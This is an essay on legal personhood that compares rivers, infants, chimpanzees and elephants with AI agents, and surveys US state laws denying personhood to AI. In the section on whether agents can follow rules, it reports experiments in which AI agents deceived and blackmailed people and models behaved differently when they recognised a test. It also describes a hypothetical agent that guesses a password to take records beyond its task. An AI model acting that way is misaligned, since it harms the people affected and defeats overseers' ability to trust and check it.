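Others reject the third. The plant on Williams's desk grows towards the light and puts out new shoots, and it seems worse off in a dark cupboard even though it feels nothing. Perhaps having goals is enough. The philosopher Lawrence Johnson extends this reasoning to ecosystems, which can come under stress and become less stable. But Harley Cahen, another philosopher, argues that stability is a by-product of many organisms pursuing their own goals. Ecologists have also come to doubt that ecosystems keep themselves in balance.

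It is hard to say what an ecosystem's interests would be. *Where Nature's Rights Go Wrong*, in the *Virginia Law Review*, finds conceptual difficulties in extending rights to biological groupings such as species and ecosystems. If beavers dam a stream, for example, the trout that need fast water may disappear while frogs multiply in the new pond. Someone representing the ecosystem would have to decide whether the dam had harmed it, whereas someone representing a baby with a broken arm would know that the baby had been harmed.

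If having goals is enough to make something a possible holder of rights, machines could hold rights too. A radiator with a thermostat has a function, and people can damage it so that it no longer performs that function. Williams expects most environmentalists to be unhappy with a theory under which cars, radiators and machine-learning algorithms could hold rights for the same reason as forests. A few writers accept this consequence, including Joshua Gellers, who argues that robotic dogs could have legal personhood.

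#### The right as a legal device

Williams therefore rejects the first step, at least for legal rights. For example, journalists have a right to protect their sources mainly because the public benefits from a free press. A journalist's own interest in keeping a source secret is too weak to justify the right, but the duty to respect it is still owed to the journalist. Similarly, companies have property rights because protecting their property is supposed to benefit society.

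Critics of nature's rights then face a choice. If a right must rest entirely on the holder's own well-being, companies, universities and states have no rights either. If the interests of others can help justify a right, a river's lack of interests doesn't exclude it, because many people and animals would benefit from a clean river.

Williams supports this by distinguishing two ways a duty can come to be owed to someone. The duty not to torture Joe is owed to Joe because of what torture would do to him, and it would exist even without a law against torture. By contrast, a duty to pay child support exists largely for the child's sake, but the law may make it owed to the parent caring for the child. In the same way, a legislature can make a duty to protect a river owed to the river itself.

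Kurki can partly avoid the choice, because he treats companies as groups of people whose shared interests count. But he also accepts that a foundation set up to preserve an old manuscript can hold rights, even if nobody on its board cares about the manuscript. He explains these rights through the interests board members have as administrators. The two people who hold the office of Te Pou Tupua would have the same kind of interest in doing their job, so Kurki could say that they hold the rights the Act gives to the river.

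The dispute would make little difference to most lawsuits. A company that dumped waste on the river bed would face the same claim from the same representative on either account. Williams's account is closer to the words of the statute, but it has a drawback. If a legislature can direct a duty to almost anything, we learn little about a river from the fact that it has rights. We learn more about what legislators wanted to protect and how they chose to do it. The river's case does not depend on its ability to follow a rule on either account.

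### An infant and an AI of ultimate value

Kurki applies the same distinctions to AI. An AI system that had ultimate value could be a purely passive legal person, with a status comparable to an infant's or a comatose person's, even if it could not make contracts or obey the law. If it had those abilities, the law could also make it an active legal person.

Kurki imagines a country that comes to believe its household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty. If the robots do have ultimate value, the Act gives them rights, as cruelty laws arguably do for animals. But their owners could still sell them or switch them off, so Kurki would probably call them legal persons only if nobody could own them and the law protected them widely, for example by treating an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

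An AI without ultimate value cannot have the same legal status as an infant. Kurki thinks such an AI could be a legal person only because of what it can do, such as bearing duties or managing a company's affairs. It might also hold some rights through an official role. If an AI ran the manuscript foundation, it could have a claim against a restorer who took the foundation's money and did no work, but it would lose that claim when a newer system replaced it.

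Kurki applies this reasoning to a case in which a property tycoon creates a company, puts an AI in sole charge of it and gives up all control. A programming error then leads the AI to run the company in a way that benefits nobody. Kurki would still treat the AI as a holder of rights for as long as the courts recognised its contracts, because a contractual duty has to be owed to someone and no human is left to whom it could be owed. He adds that a legal system which allowed this would probably be making a moral mistake. The example weakens his case against rivers, since it shows that he will accept a rights holder with no interests when there is no better candidate. He can reply that a river, unlike this AI, has human administrators.

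Chesterman divides the reasons for granting legal personality along similar lines. An instrumental reason is that it would be useful, for instance in making clear who has to pay, and an inherent reason is that the entity deserves it. Chesterman thinks neither kind of reason is yet strong enough to justify legal personality for AI. The comparison with an infant could supply only an inherent reason, and it would need evidence that something matters to the AI. Perfect obedience to the law would not be such evidence, just as a baby's inability to obey is no evidence that nothing matters to the baby.

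### Courts that asked for duties first

Some American courts have made the ability to owe duties a condition of having at least one important right. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, asked a New York court to free Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him in a cage in Gloversville. The group applied for habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court makes whoever is holding a prisoner justify the detention. It submitted statements from primatologists about chimpanzees' memory, self-awareness and ability to plan.

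#### Tommy the chimpanzee

An appeals court rejected the application in December 2014, in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project v. Lavery*. The judges found no earlier case that treated an animal as a person for this purpose. They also relied on the idea of a social contract, in which people accept obligations to society and receive rights in exchange. They reasoned that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer in court for what they do, so it would be inappropriate to give them the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects. They added that the campaigners could ask the state legislature for more protection.

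The judges also relied on *Black's Law Dictionary*, which quoted the jurist John Salmond as defining a person as any being that the law regards as capable of "rights and duties". Salmond had written "rights *or* duties". The Nonhuman Rights Project noticed the mistake, and in 2017 the dictionary's editor agreed to correct it. Under Salmond's wording, being capable of rights is enough to be a person, so his definition does not show that a person must be able to bear duties.

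In a footnote, the judges anticipated the objection about infants and comatose people. They wrote that some humans are less able than others to bear duties, but that "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility".

The campaigners tried again for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. This time they submitted evidence, including a statement from the primatologist Jane Goodall, that chimpanzees do have duties within their own communities. In 2017 a different New York appeals court held that this did not amount to an ability to bear legal duties. Infants and comatose people cannot bear legal duties either, but the judges said that they are still human beings and "members of the human community".

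New York's highest court declined to hear a further appeal in 2018. One of its judges, Eugene Fahey, agreed with the outcome but rejected the reasoning about duties. He pointed out that nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant or for a parent with dementia. He wrote that a chimpanzee may not be a person, but "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing".

#### Happy the elephant

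The same court ruled in June 2022 on Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. In a 2005 experiment, she repeatedly touched a white cross on her head that she could see only in a mirror, which the researchers took as a sign of self-awareness. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted a court to send her to a sanctuary.

The court rejected the application by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore, writing for the majority, held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. The majority repeated the collective form of the argument about duties, saying that animals, unlike the human species, cannot bear legal duties individually or as a group. It said companies are different because humans act through them and they bear duties as well as rights.

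The majority also worried that if Happy could use habeas corpus, judges would have to decide which other animals could, and people might bring cases about pets, farm animals and animals in medical research. It thought such a large change should come from the legislature. This is a better argument than the one about duties because it gives judges a reason to be cautious without implying that animals cannot have rights.

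Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent noted that judges had granted habeas corpus to enslaved people, and had used it for wives and children, when the law denied these groups many of the rights of free men. He concluded that a court could ask whether Happy's particular confinement was unjust without first deciding whether she is a person with a full set of rights and duties. Judge Jenny Rivera, in a separate dissent, argued that the confinement was unjust because the zoo held an intelligent and social animal in an unnatural setting for people to look at. Neither dissenter accepted that Happy's inability to bear duties should decide the case.

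#### Five elephants in Colorado

In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar application for five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado Springs. Colorado's habeas corpus statute is for a "person", and the court held that an elephant is not one, however intelligent or sociable. The decision depended mainly on what legislators had meant by that word, so it is weak evidence about whether rights require duties. The legislature could change the result by amending the statute.

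Courts in other countries have recognized animals' rights without making them conditional on duties. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in the city's zoo, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. Ecuador's Constitutional Court also recognized an animal's rights in the Estrellita case.

### Does belonging to humanity explain an infant's rights?

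The New York courts' reply about humans collectively weakens the same-holder claim considerably. The original claim is about individuals, but the reply allows an individual that can't owe duties to have rights if it belongs to a group whose members generally can. Infants are no longer a counterexample, but a court now needs a reason for choosing one group over another. Tommy and humans are all great apes, for example, so a court would have to explain why the relevant group is humans rather than great apes.

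*Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?* assumes that a difference in species, like a difference in race, cannot by itself justify different treatment. Anyone who gives a right to humans and denies it to animals must therefore point to some other relevant difference. One possible difference is the ability to bear duties, but it does not separate all humans from all chimpanzees, because babies don't have it.

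Those who draw the line at species think the question should be asked about kinds of being rather than individuals. In *Animal rights and wrongs*, Scruton (1996) complains that campaigners' focus on suffering leads them to overlook the distinction on which traditional morality is based, between moral beings and the rest of nature. Carl Cohen, defending medical research on animals in 1986, argued that humans should not be tested one by one for the capacity for moral judgment. In his view, humans are the *kind* of being that can make moral judgments, so a disability does not remove anyone from the moral community.

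Courts that tested humans one at a time could make mistakes or be influenced by prejudice, and the people most at risk would be those least able to object. This is a good practical reason for a rule that every human has basic rights, but such a rule doesn't require anyone to exclude chimpanzees.

Species membership has two weaknesses as an explanation of why infants have rights. One is that it would deny rights to an exceptional animal that could bear duties. Suppose a single chimpanzee learned to understand laws, keep promises and pay fines from its earnings. Its species would still be generally unable to bear duties, so the collective test would deny it rights even if it met every duty it had. The chimpanzee's performance of its duties would then count for nothing under a theory that began by stressing the importance of duties.

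The other weakness is that species membership cannot explain which rights an infant has. Mia, the baby who inherited a house, has a right to food and a right not to be hit, but no right to vote. Being human does not explain why she has the first two rights and lacks the third. Her interests do, because a newborn can be hungry or in pain but has no use for a vote. The interest theory also explains why she has a right to food even if she won't live long enough to owe anyone a conduct duty.

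#### The river as a member of no species

New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, though the river does not belong to a duty-bearing species. If having any legal rights required belonging to such a species, section 14 of the river's Act could not have given it rights. A defender of the collective reply can respond in several ways.

The simplest option is to limit the reply to habeas corpus, which protects physical liberty. A river has no use for this right because it has no desires and gravity determines where it flows. The New York judges also left the legislature free to protect animals further, so they need not deny that a parliament can give rights to a river. This response is reasonable, but it reduces the argument about duties to a policy for judges who have no statute to guide them.

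Another response, from Kurki, is that people hold the river's rights and only the wording suggests otherwise. That would preserve the link between rights and humanity. But Kurki's theory would not support the judges who ruled against Tommy. Chimpanzees are sentient, so on his account they could be passive legal persons, and the protection sought for Tommy, freedom from being kept in a cage, was passive. The judges required an active ability, answering for one's conduct, for a passive protection that babies receive without having that ability.

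A defender could also say that the river satisfies the original test, since section 14 gives it duties and Te Pou Tupua performs them. The majority in Happy's case dealt with companies in this way. But the river's duties are in practice the duties of an owner, and an elephant could have those too. New York already lets people set up trusts for their pets. If the legislature let Happy own a fund in her name, a trustee could file a tax return for her just as Mia's parents do for Mia.

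The defender therefore has to choose which kind of duty counts. If ownership duties are enough, the river qualifies, and so could any animal with some money and a trustee. If a rights holder must be able to obey conduct duties, Happy doesn't qualify, but neither do the river and the baby. Counting members of a species that can obey such duties would include the baby but still exclude the river. One could argue that the river qualifies through its people, since the Act describes Te Awa Tupua as made up of many communities, which would make it resemble a company with human members. That argument would not help with Ecuador, where a forest has rights, owes nothing and has no office to owe anything on its behalf.

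## What rights without duties show about duties without rights

The proposal to give AI agents duties without rights relies partly on cases such as infants, comatose people and rivers, which O'Keefe and colleagues use to argue that rights and duties are "severable", meaning that the law can give an entity either one without the other. These cases show that an entity can have rights without duties. But whether AI agents could have duties without rights depends mainly on what they are like, and rivers and infants are poor evidence about that.

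### The argument step by step

For the idea that rights and duties can come apart, O'Keefe and colleagues cite Wein (1992), in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, an early article on automation and the law. Their own argument has four steps:

1. The law protects children, comatose people and features of the environment.
2. It imposes fewer duties on them than on competent adults, because they have little or no ability to reason about other people's rights and adjust their behaviour.
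3. An entity can therefore have rights without duties.
4. An entity could therefore have duties without rights.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the step before it. A bus driver must have a driving licence. Millions of licence holders have never driven a bus, but that doesn't show that a person could lawfully drive one without a licence. The converse of the same-holder claim, that whoever owes duties must also hold rights, has the same form as the rule for bus drivers. A baby with rights and no duties is consistent with it, just as a licence holder who has never driven a bus is consistent with the rule.

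On the grid of four combinations, the two claims require different cells to be empty.

| Claim | Cell that must be empty | What would disprove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever holds rights owes duties | Rights without duties | One infant, adult or ecosystem with rights and no duties |
| Whoever owes duties holds rights | Duties without rights | One entity with duties and no rights |

If every country gave its rivers rights without duties, that would add thousands of new counterexamples to the claim in the top row but none to the claim in the bottom row.

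#### What would close the gap

The argument needs another premise. The bus driver's licence is a counterexample to the simplest one, that whenever one thing can exist without a second, the second can exist without the first.

A better premise is that rights and duties depend on different traits, and either trait can occur without the other. O'Keefe and colleagues come close to stating this. In their view, the law protects an entity because something about it is worth protecting, and can impose duties on an entity because it responds to legal reasoning. Babies support half of the premise because they have interests but cannot follow rules. An example of the other half would be something that can follow rules but has no interests worth protecting, which rules out both babies and rivers because neither can follow rules.

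Another possible premise is that a parliament can attach any rights and duties to anything it likes. The Whanganui River is good evidence for this, because New Zealand gave it all the duties of a legal person, while Ecuador gave its rivers and forests none. The difference must come from the lawmakers rather than the rivers. But this premise shows only that a parliament could pass a law giving AI duties without rights, which some opponents already accept. Chesterman writes that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

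O'Keefe and colleagues can defend their conclusion more directly, without mentioning infants. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to collect a competitor's prices, and the agent guesses a password and downloads the competitor's customer records. To decide whether the agent breached a duty, a judge would compare what it did with the law on unauthorised access. The judge wouldn't need to know whether the agent can own property or sue. O'Keefe and colleagues make this point briefly when they write that their proposal needs only a way to tell whether an agent's action would violate a duty. This argument is enough to show that duties without rights are coherent, but not that they would be fair or would work.

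#### Duties without personhood

Adrian McCullagh argues that AI systems cannot hold property, act as trustees or "bear responsibility in their own right" because they lack legal personality (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026). This agrees with O'Keefe and colleagues' account of current law. But it is doubtful that the law must make responsibility depend on personality, because the Spanish pension funds described by Hernandez Delgado can be fined in their own name without being legal persons. Bankruptcy estates in the United States also lack full personhood, yet they have their own tax numbers and can sue and be sued.

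These examples show that an entity can owe duties without being a legal person, but not that it can owe duties without having any rights. A bankruptcy estate has assets set aside for it and can go to court to recover more, so it is closer to a person with a few rights than to the proposed AI agent with none.

### From fewer duties to none

O'Keefe and colleagues change their wording between the second and third steps of the argument. They first write that the law imposes "fewer duties" on children and the others than on competent adults, but then write of "rights bearers that are not simultaneously duty holders", which means entities with no duties.

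Only the weaker description fits several of their examples. The Whanganui River and Mia, the baby who inherited a house, have duties as owners, and English prosecutors can charge a ten-year-old with theft.

There is a similar change from entities whose "rights or interests" the law protects to entities that have rights. The list also includes human fetuses, future generations and corpses. A corpse has no duties, but a law against disturbing graves may protect the family's feelings without giving the corpse a right. Alexander and colleagues make the same point about animals, which benefit from welfare laws although the law still classes them as objects.

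The same-holder claim still fails, because nature in Ecuador is a counterexample. The change of wording matters more for what the reverse arrangement should look like. If a river or a child has rights and *fewer* duties than a competent adult, the reverse is an AI agent with duties and *fewer* rights, rather than no rights.

Some rights may be hard to avoid once an agent has ownership duties. Suppose a court orders an agent to pay €20,000 to a customer it deceived. The money could come from the reserved budget that Hernandez Delgado suggests. If the agent's developer owns that budget, the developer is paying. If the agent owns it, the agent has property, and so has at least one right. New Zealand's Parliament had to deal with the duties that came with the property it gave the river, and a parliament that gave an AI agent debts would likewise have to deal with the property needed to pay them.

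Conduct duties don't create this difficulty, because an agent with no money can still refrain from deceiving people. The closest arrangement to duties without rights would therefore put conduct duties on the agent and leave the debts to the people behind it. The definition of a legal actor covers this arrangement, and it also covers an agent with a small fund of its own.

### What the reverse case requires

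The law protects a newborn because she has interests, and it exempts her from duties of conduct because she cannot follow rules. The same reasoning would justify duties without rights only for an entity that can follow rules and has no interests the law should protect. An AI agent that could follow rules and also had such interests would be more like a competent adult, and the infant's case would give no reason to deny it rights.

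O'Keefe and colleagues discuss this problem in two footnotes. In one, they call enslaved people the "troublesome historical exception", the only earlier example of duties without rights. They suggest there have been no others since abolition because every natural entity that responds to legal reasoning is human, and societies now recognise that all humans should have rights. On this explanation, duties have not otherwise existed without rights because the only entities able to obey the law have also had interests. AI agents could be the first entities able to obey the law without having interests.

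In the other footnote, they say they aren't ruling out that an AI could have interests the law ought to protect. They cite the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that some AI systems in the near future may be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for their own sake. They leave the question to future research.

An article about making AI agents obey the law can reasonably leave this question open. But an answer is half of what the comparison with infants needs in order to show that withholding rights from an AI agent would be fair.

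Uncertainty about whether AI systems have interests is a weaker objection to giving them duties than to penalizing them. If some have interests, they already lack legal protection, and forbidding them to defraud people would not make that worse. A penalty might, for example if a court could order an agent's deletion and nobody was responsible for representing it.

#### Can an AI agent follow rules?

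O'Keefe and colleagues think existing systems show some ability to reason about laws and comply with them. Hernandez Delgado doubts this compliance would last. In 2025 experiments by the AI company Anthropic, agents deceived and blackmailed people, often despite explicit instructions not to. In research from 2024, models recognised they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour to pass. Hernandez Delgado worries about "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only while someone is checking.

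An agent that behaves well during a test and badly afterwards would be dangerous, but it would still meet the condition, because it has shown that it can tell what the rule requires. Similarly, drivers who slow down only when they see a police car still have a duty to keep to the speed limit. The condition excludes things like rivers, which would behave the same whether or not the rule existed.

Hernandez Delgado also points out that a law's wording and its purpose can diverge. If a rule required lenders to give borrowers the terms of a loan in writing, an agent could comply by sending 900 pages five minutes before the deadline. To serve the rule's purpose, it would have to understand what borrowers need in order to decide, and Hernandez Delgado thinks this takes moral or social judgment. An agent with such judgment would understand other people's interests without necessarily having any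 of its own, though people may find it harder to believe that it has none.

#### Can an agent follow rules and have no interests?

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) gives the most direct support for this view. Hoel and Aguirre argue that an AI would deserve human-like rights only if it had a unified conscious life that lasted over time and included good and bad experiences. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, but they don't rule out artificial consciousness in general. They also recommend that developers use "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. A developer who succeeded would have deliberately built a system that can follow rules but can't suffer.

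Whether that would be enough depends on what counts as an interest. If anything with a goal has interests, then an agent that pursues a task for a week has them even if it feels nothing, but so does a thermostat. The condition is therefore that the agent has no interests *the law should protect*, and the most widely accepted test of whether it has such interests is whether it is conscious.

Sebastian Benthall and Christoph Salge, by contrast, give a reason to think that anything that can be responsible also has interests. In the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Benthall & Salge on AI and Legal Responsibility* (2026), they reject the view that legal responsibility is only a useful fiction. They argue that an entity can be legally responsible for its actions only if it has intrinsic motivations, which they trace to a kind of autonomy found in living systems. Something with its own motivations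 can presumably succeed or fail by its own standards, which makes it a plausible holder of interests. If Benthall and Salge are right, the cell for duties without rights is empty for a deeper reason than the one in the footnote. We can't test this against the history of human law, because every being so far able to follow the law has been a human with both responsibility and interests.

The best reply is that a duty can be useful even if nobody deserves blame for breaking it, because it still tells its bearer what to do and gives a court a standard for judging what happened. O'Keefe and colleagues take this practical approach to mental states, asking which way of attributing intentions to AI agents would best protect people, whatever is going on inside the agents. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly argue that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for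 particular purposes without regarding the system as a person or as conscious, and they apply this to lawsuits over deaths that families blame on a chatbot. But they also want responsibility to stay with humans, so their approach supports attributing actions to AI more than it supports giving AI duties.

#### Something to lose

A fine deters people because they want to keep their money. An agent that wants nothing would be indifferent to a fine, a suspension or its own deletion. Its lack of interests would make it fair to withhold rights from it, but would also make ordinary penalties useless.

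Wulf Kaal's abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), describes how a reputation record can give an agent something to lose. An agent with a good record may avoid misconduct to keep it. It may also accept a temporary pause if it can keep its record and whatever it needs to resume work, and if enough of what it wants can wait. An indefinite pause weakens or even reverses this incentive. The scheme therefore works better if the agent can rely on getting its record back, and such a guarantee starts to resemble a right.

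Hernandez Delgado describes another solution, drafted by the law professor Gabriel Weil. Suppose an AI agent translates a contract for a company. The company makes an enforceable agreement with trusted human intermediaries to provide a reward, such as extra computing time, if the translation is good. The intermediaries promise to pass the reward on to the agent. The agent has no right to enforce that promise, but it has an incentive to translate well as long as it trusts the intermediaries.

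O'Keefe and colleagues mostly avoid the problem, because an agent built to refuse illegal orders doesn't need to fear a penalty. Their position is consistent, but it moves much of the practical burden onto developers. If such an agent breaks the law, fining it achieves little, and it is more useful to ask why its developer's methods failed.

Someone who suspects that AI agents will have interests could instead give them both rights and duties. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, see good reasons to consider this for some future systems, including human safety. They argue that under American law, even an AI with a right to continued existence could be subject to a compulsory off-switch, if using it suspended the AI reversibly and preserved its state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Kaal draws a similar distinction based on the agent's incentives rather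 than a right to exist.

### Are rivers the wrong comparison?

Even if an AI agent met both conditions, several writers see differences between rivers and AI agents that might make the comparison misleading.

#### The river as an object

Alexander and colleagues deny that a river is ever a legal person. They argue that a parliament can create or abolish this kind of legal person but not a river, so the two cannot be the same thing. The river remains an object, and the legal person is an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. Its purpose is to give Indigenous groups a more culturally appropriate arrangement than ordinary ownership. If this is correct, the Whanganui is not an example of rights without duties, because the river has no rights and the organisation has duties as well as rights.

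The argument about abolition is weaker than it looks. A government can remove a cathedral from its list of protected buildings without demolishing it, but the cathedral really was on the list. Legal personhood could likewise be a status that a river gains and loses. Oza (2026) argues in *Personification in Private Law* that private law can personify a river or an idol because of how it assigns the exercise of legal powers, and that personification creates a new centre of decision-making authority. Te Pou Tupua, which must act in the river's interests, fits that description.

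O'Keefe and colleagues could also drop the river as an example without losing much. Alexander and colleagues count infants as persons in their own right, so infants remain an example of rights with few or no duties. The river is treated as an object because people have to supply its will and agency. An AI agent that can read a statute and decline an illegal order doesn't depend on people for these in the same way.

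#### Protecting a river and restraining an agent

Chesterman describes legal personality for rivers as a fiction "designed to safeguard rather than empower". People can pollute or dam a river, and its legal status gives somebody a way to stop them. An AI agent can act for itself, and giving it a similar status might increase its power or let the companies that made it avoid blame. Chesterman would accept a more limited status for AI in areas such as automated trading. The AI could act on a human's behalf but never in its own name, and liability would always lead back to a person.

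This is a good objection to giving AI agents a river's legal status. It is a weaker objection to giving them duties without rights, because a duty restricts whoever owes it. An agent that gained only a duty not to deceive customers would have no new power to own property, sue or vote.

Companies might still hide behind their agents. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users should also have a duty to make sure their agents follow the law. When a trainee at an accountancy firm falsifies a client's books, the trainee's guilt doesn't excuse a partner who ignored the warning signs. They add that leaving AI agents without duties would create another loophole. A debt collector's employee must not threaten people, but an AI agent doing the same job would have no such duty, so a firm could reduce the duties owed to the public by replacing its staff with agents. The reply works only if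 lawmakers adopt both parts, because a statute that put duties on agents but none on developers could produce the result that Chesterman fears.

#### The humans behind every non-human person

In the abstract of a 2026 article that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan compares AI with the associations of Roman law, companies, Hindu idols, Islamic charitable endowments and rivers. For two thousand years, non-human persons like these have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. A temple deity in India can own property, take part in lawsuits and owe money (Das Acevedo 2023, *Deities' Rights?*), but a human has to sign its cheques. AI agents reverse this pattern because they can act without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human who is responsible for them.

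O'Keefe and colleagues accept much of this history. They write that existing law regulates companies and governments through the humans who act for them, and that it ultimately addresses all its commands to human beings. They present duties for AI agents as a break with that practice, so the lack of a precedent shouldn't surprise them. They can also explain why the officeholders were necessary. An idol cannot obey an order to repair its temple, so somebody must obey for it, but an agent that can follow rules doesn't need anyone to do this.

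But besides following rules, officeholders hold the money, answer questions in court and can be ordered to stop. Rajagopalan therefore distinguishes three situations: one firm builds and runs the agent, different known firms build it and run it, or nobody can identify who built it or who runs it. In the last situation, five existing approaches to liability all fail because there is no responsible person to apply them to. Making the agent a legal person would not help, since it would still have no representative or assets, and a court would still have no way to shut it down. Giving the agent only a duty would leave the same gaps. A court can appoint a guardian for a baby with no known parents, but not for an agent it cannot find.

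Seán Boddy and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), are concerned about the same gap. They cite an attack by autonomous AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and consider "legal bodies" for agents whose principal is hidden or doesn't exist. Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. Agents would need registration, verified identities, financial backing and traceable records, and authorities could suspend them.

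Duties for AI agents are compatible with all of these measures and may depend on them. An agent designed to follow the law might keep following it after its operator disappeared, with no human left to deter. But a statutory duty would not change the behaviour of an agent designed to ignore the law and released anonymously. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical barriers to keep such agents off large-scale computing infrastructure, but the people who run data centres would have to enforce them.

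## Laws that deny personhood to rivers and AI together

Some American states have tried to settle the legal status of AI before a court has to. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to AI and to natural features such as lakes in the same sentence, and North Dakota excludes both from its definition of "person". The legislators treated the two as one problem, but O'Keefe and colleagues treat them as opposites, since a lake might have rights without duties and an AI agent might have duties without rights.

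### Three statutes

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. Tammy Nichols, a Republican representative, initially introduced a bill that denied personhood to "animals", which read literally includes humans, and made no exception for companies. Her replacement bill fixed both problems. Under the resulting statute, AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood", while cities, companies and other recognised organisations keep theirs. The law doesn't define personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, gives the fullest account of how Idaho and Utah passed their laws.

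North Dakota followed in 2023 with a weaker law. The original bill would have denied AI, animals, natural features, companies and governments both personhood and "any right personhood entails". A Senate committee replaced the whole text with a change to a definition. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) only excludes "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. Liebman doesn't count it as a nonpersonhood statute, because it governs how courts read a word and doesn't prohibit anything.

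The Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024) has the longest list of exclusions. Under this law, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood ..." eleven kinds of thing, including AI, bodies of water, land, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts, city councils, agencies that make rules, and the Legislature itself.

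Florida passed a narrower law in 2020, which stops cities and counties from giving legal rights to nature and doesn't mention AI. In Orange County, 89% of voters had approved a charter amendment protecting waterways, but the state law overrode it, according to Inside Climate News' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*.

### What the sponsors feared

Nichols told an Idaho committee that bodies of water, trees and AI were gaining personhood elsewhere, and that this made the rights of "our children, grandchildren" equal to those of animals and AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) also quotes her as saying, "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences."

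But giving a river rights doesn't take any away from a child. A baby's right to food puts a duty on her parents, and they have that duty whether or not rivers have rights. The fear makes more sense where two parties want the same thing, as when a farming family needs water that a lake's guardian wants to keep in the lake.

The sponsors were largely concerned about competition of that kind. Nichols said that groups were using personhood to keep natural resources "from being utilized", and that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it worried about personhood for farm animals. NDCAN, a North Dakota group campaigning for the bill there, likewise warns on its page *House Bill 1361* that personhood for bodies of water would limit access to natural resources.

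In Utah, the Great Salt Lake is drying up, and campaigners wanted a law recognising its right to exist and have enough water, with an adviser or advisory body to represent it. Walt Brooks, the Republican who sponsored Utah's bill, complained that environmentalists were "arming themselves" with legal personhood. A student told the committee about a survey in which 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the lake. Brooks and Nichols evidently worried that rights for nature would be effective.

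The fears about AI were more varied. Cole Christensen, the sponsor in North Dakota, had read an article suggesting that the usual definition of a legal person, a subject of rights and obligations, was probably broad enough to include an AI inventor. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) include his testimony and letters from residents. One resident feared that computers would realise they were smarter than humans and want human rights. Another, an electrical engineer called Richard Jensen, wrote that anyone can copy an AI as easily as a file, and that whoever built it will face no consequences if there is no person or bank account to sue.

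Jensen supported the bill as a way to protect human rights, but his example is about duties. In it, an AI takes the blame, and the danger would be the same if the AI had no rights.

The sponsors' evidence was often poor. Asked whether anyone was seeking personhood for nonhumans in Idaho, Nichols said no and called her bill "proactive". She offered three examples from elsewhere, and Liebman found that none of them was accurate:

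- *A tree in Georgia* that, according to local legend, owns itself. Nichols said it had gained personhood and a house, but no judge has ever ruled on its status.
- *Sandra, an orangutan* who moved from Argentina to a sanctuary in Florida. Nichols said that her personhood came with her under an agreement. There was no such agreement, and an Argentine appeals court had already set aside the finding that she was a person.
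- *A planned robot brothel in Houston*, whose robots Nichols said were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this, and the city banned the business.

### Later bills about AI

Bills since 2025 have concentrated on AI and on the people who might hide behind it.

In Oklahoma, the Republican representative Cody Maynard argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies should not be able to blame it for accidents (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). His bill covered AI systems and "other non-human inanimate objects" (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee*, 2026). The House passed it 94 to 2, and a Senate committee approved it (PRIA, *Oklahoma HB 3546*, 2026). The bill then stalled in the Senate, and Maynard said he would look at ways to bring some of his ideas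 back (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026).

Ohio's bill goes further than the others. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that it would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood, marriage, owning property, leading a business and "bearing liability". The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, was mainly concerned with blame. According to his remarks in the Highland County Press, he wanted courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page. It will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of December, because it belongs to the 2025–2026 session.

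In September 2026, Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in Kentucky that would confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

| State | What the measure covers | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Idaho** | AI, nature, animals and objects | Law since 2022; House 50–17, Senate 30–5 | Liebman |
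| **North Dakota** | The same, but only in defining "person" | Law since 2023; House 85–5, Senate 47–0 | North Dakota Legislative Assembly |
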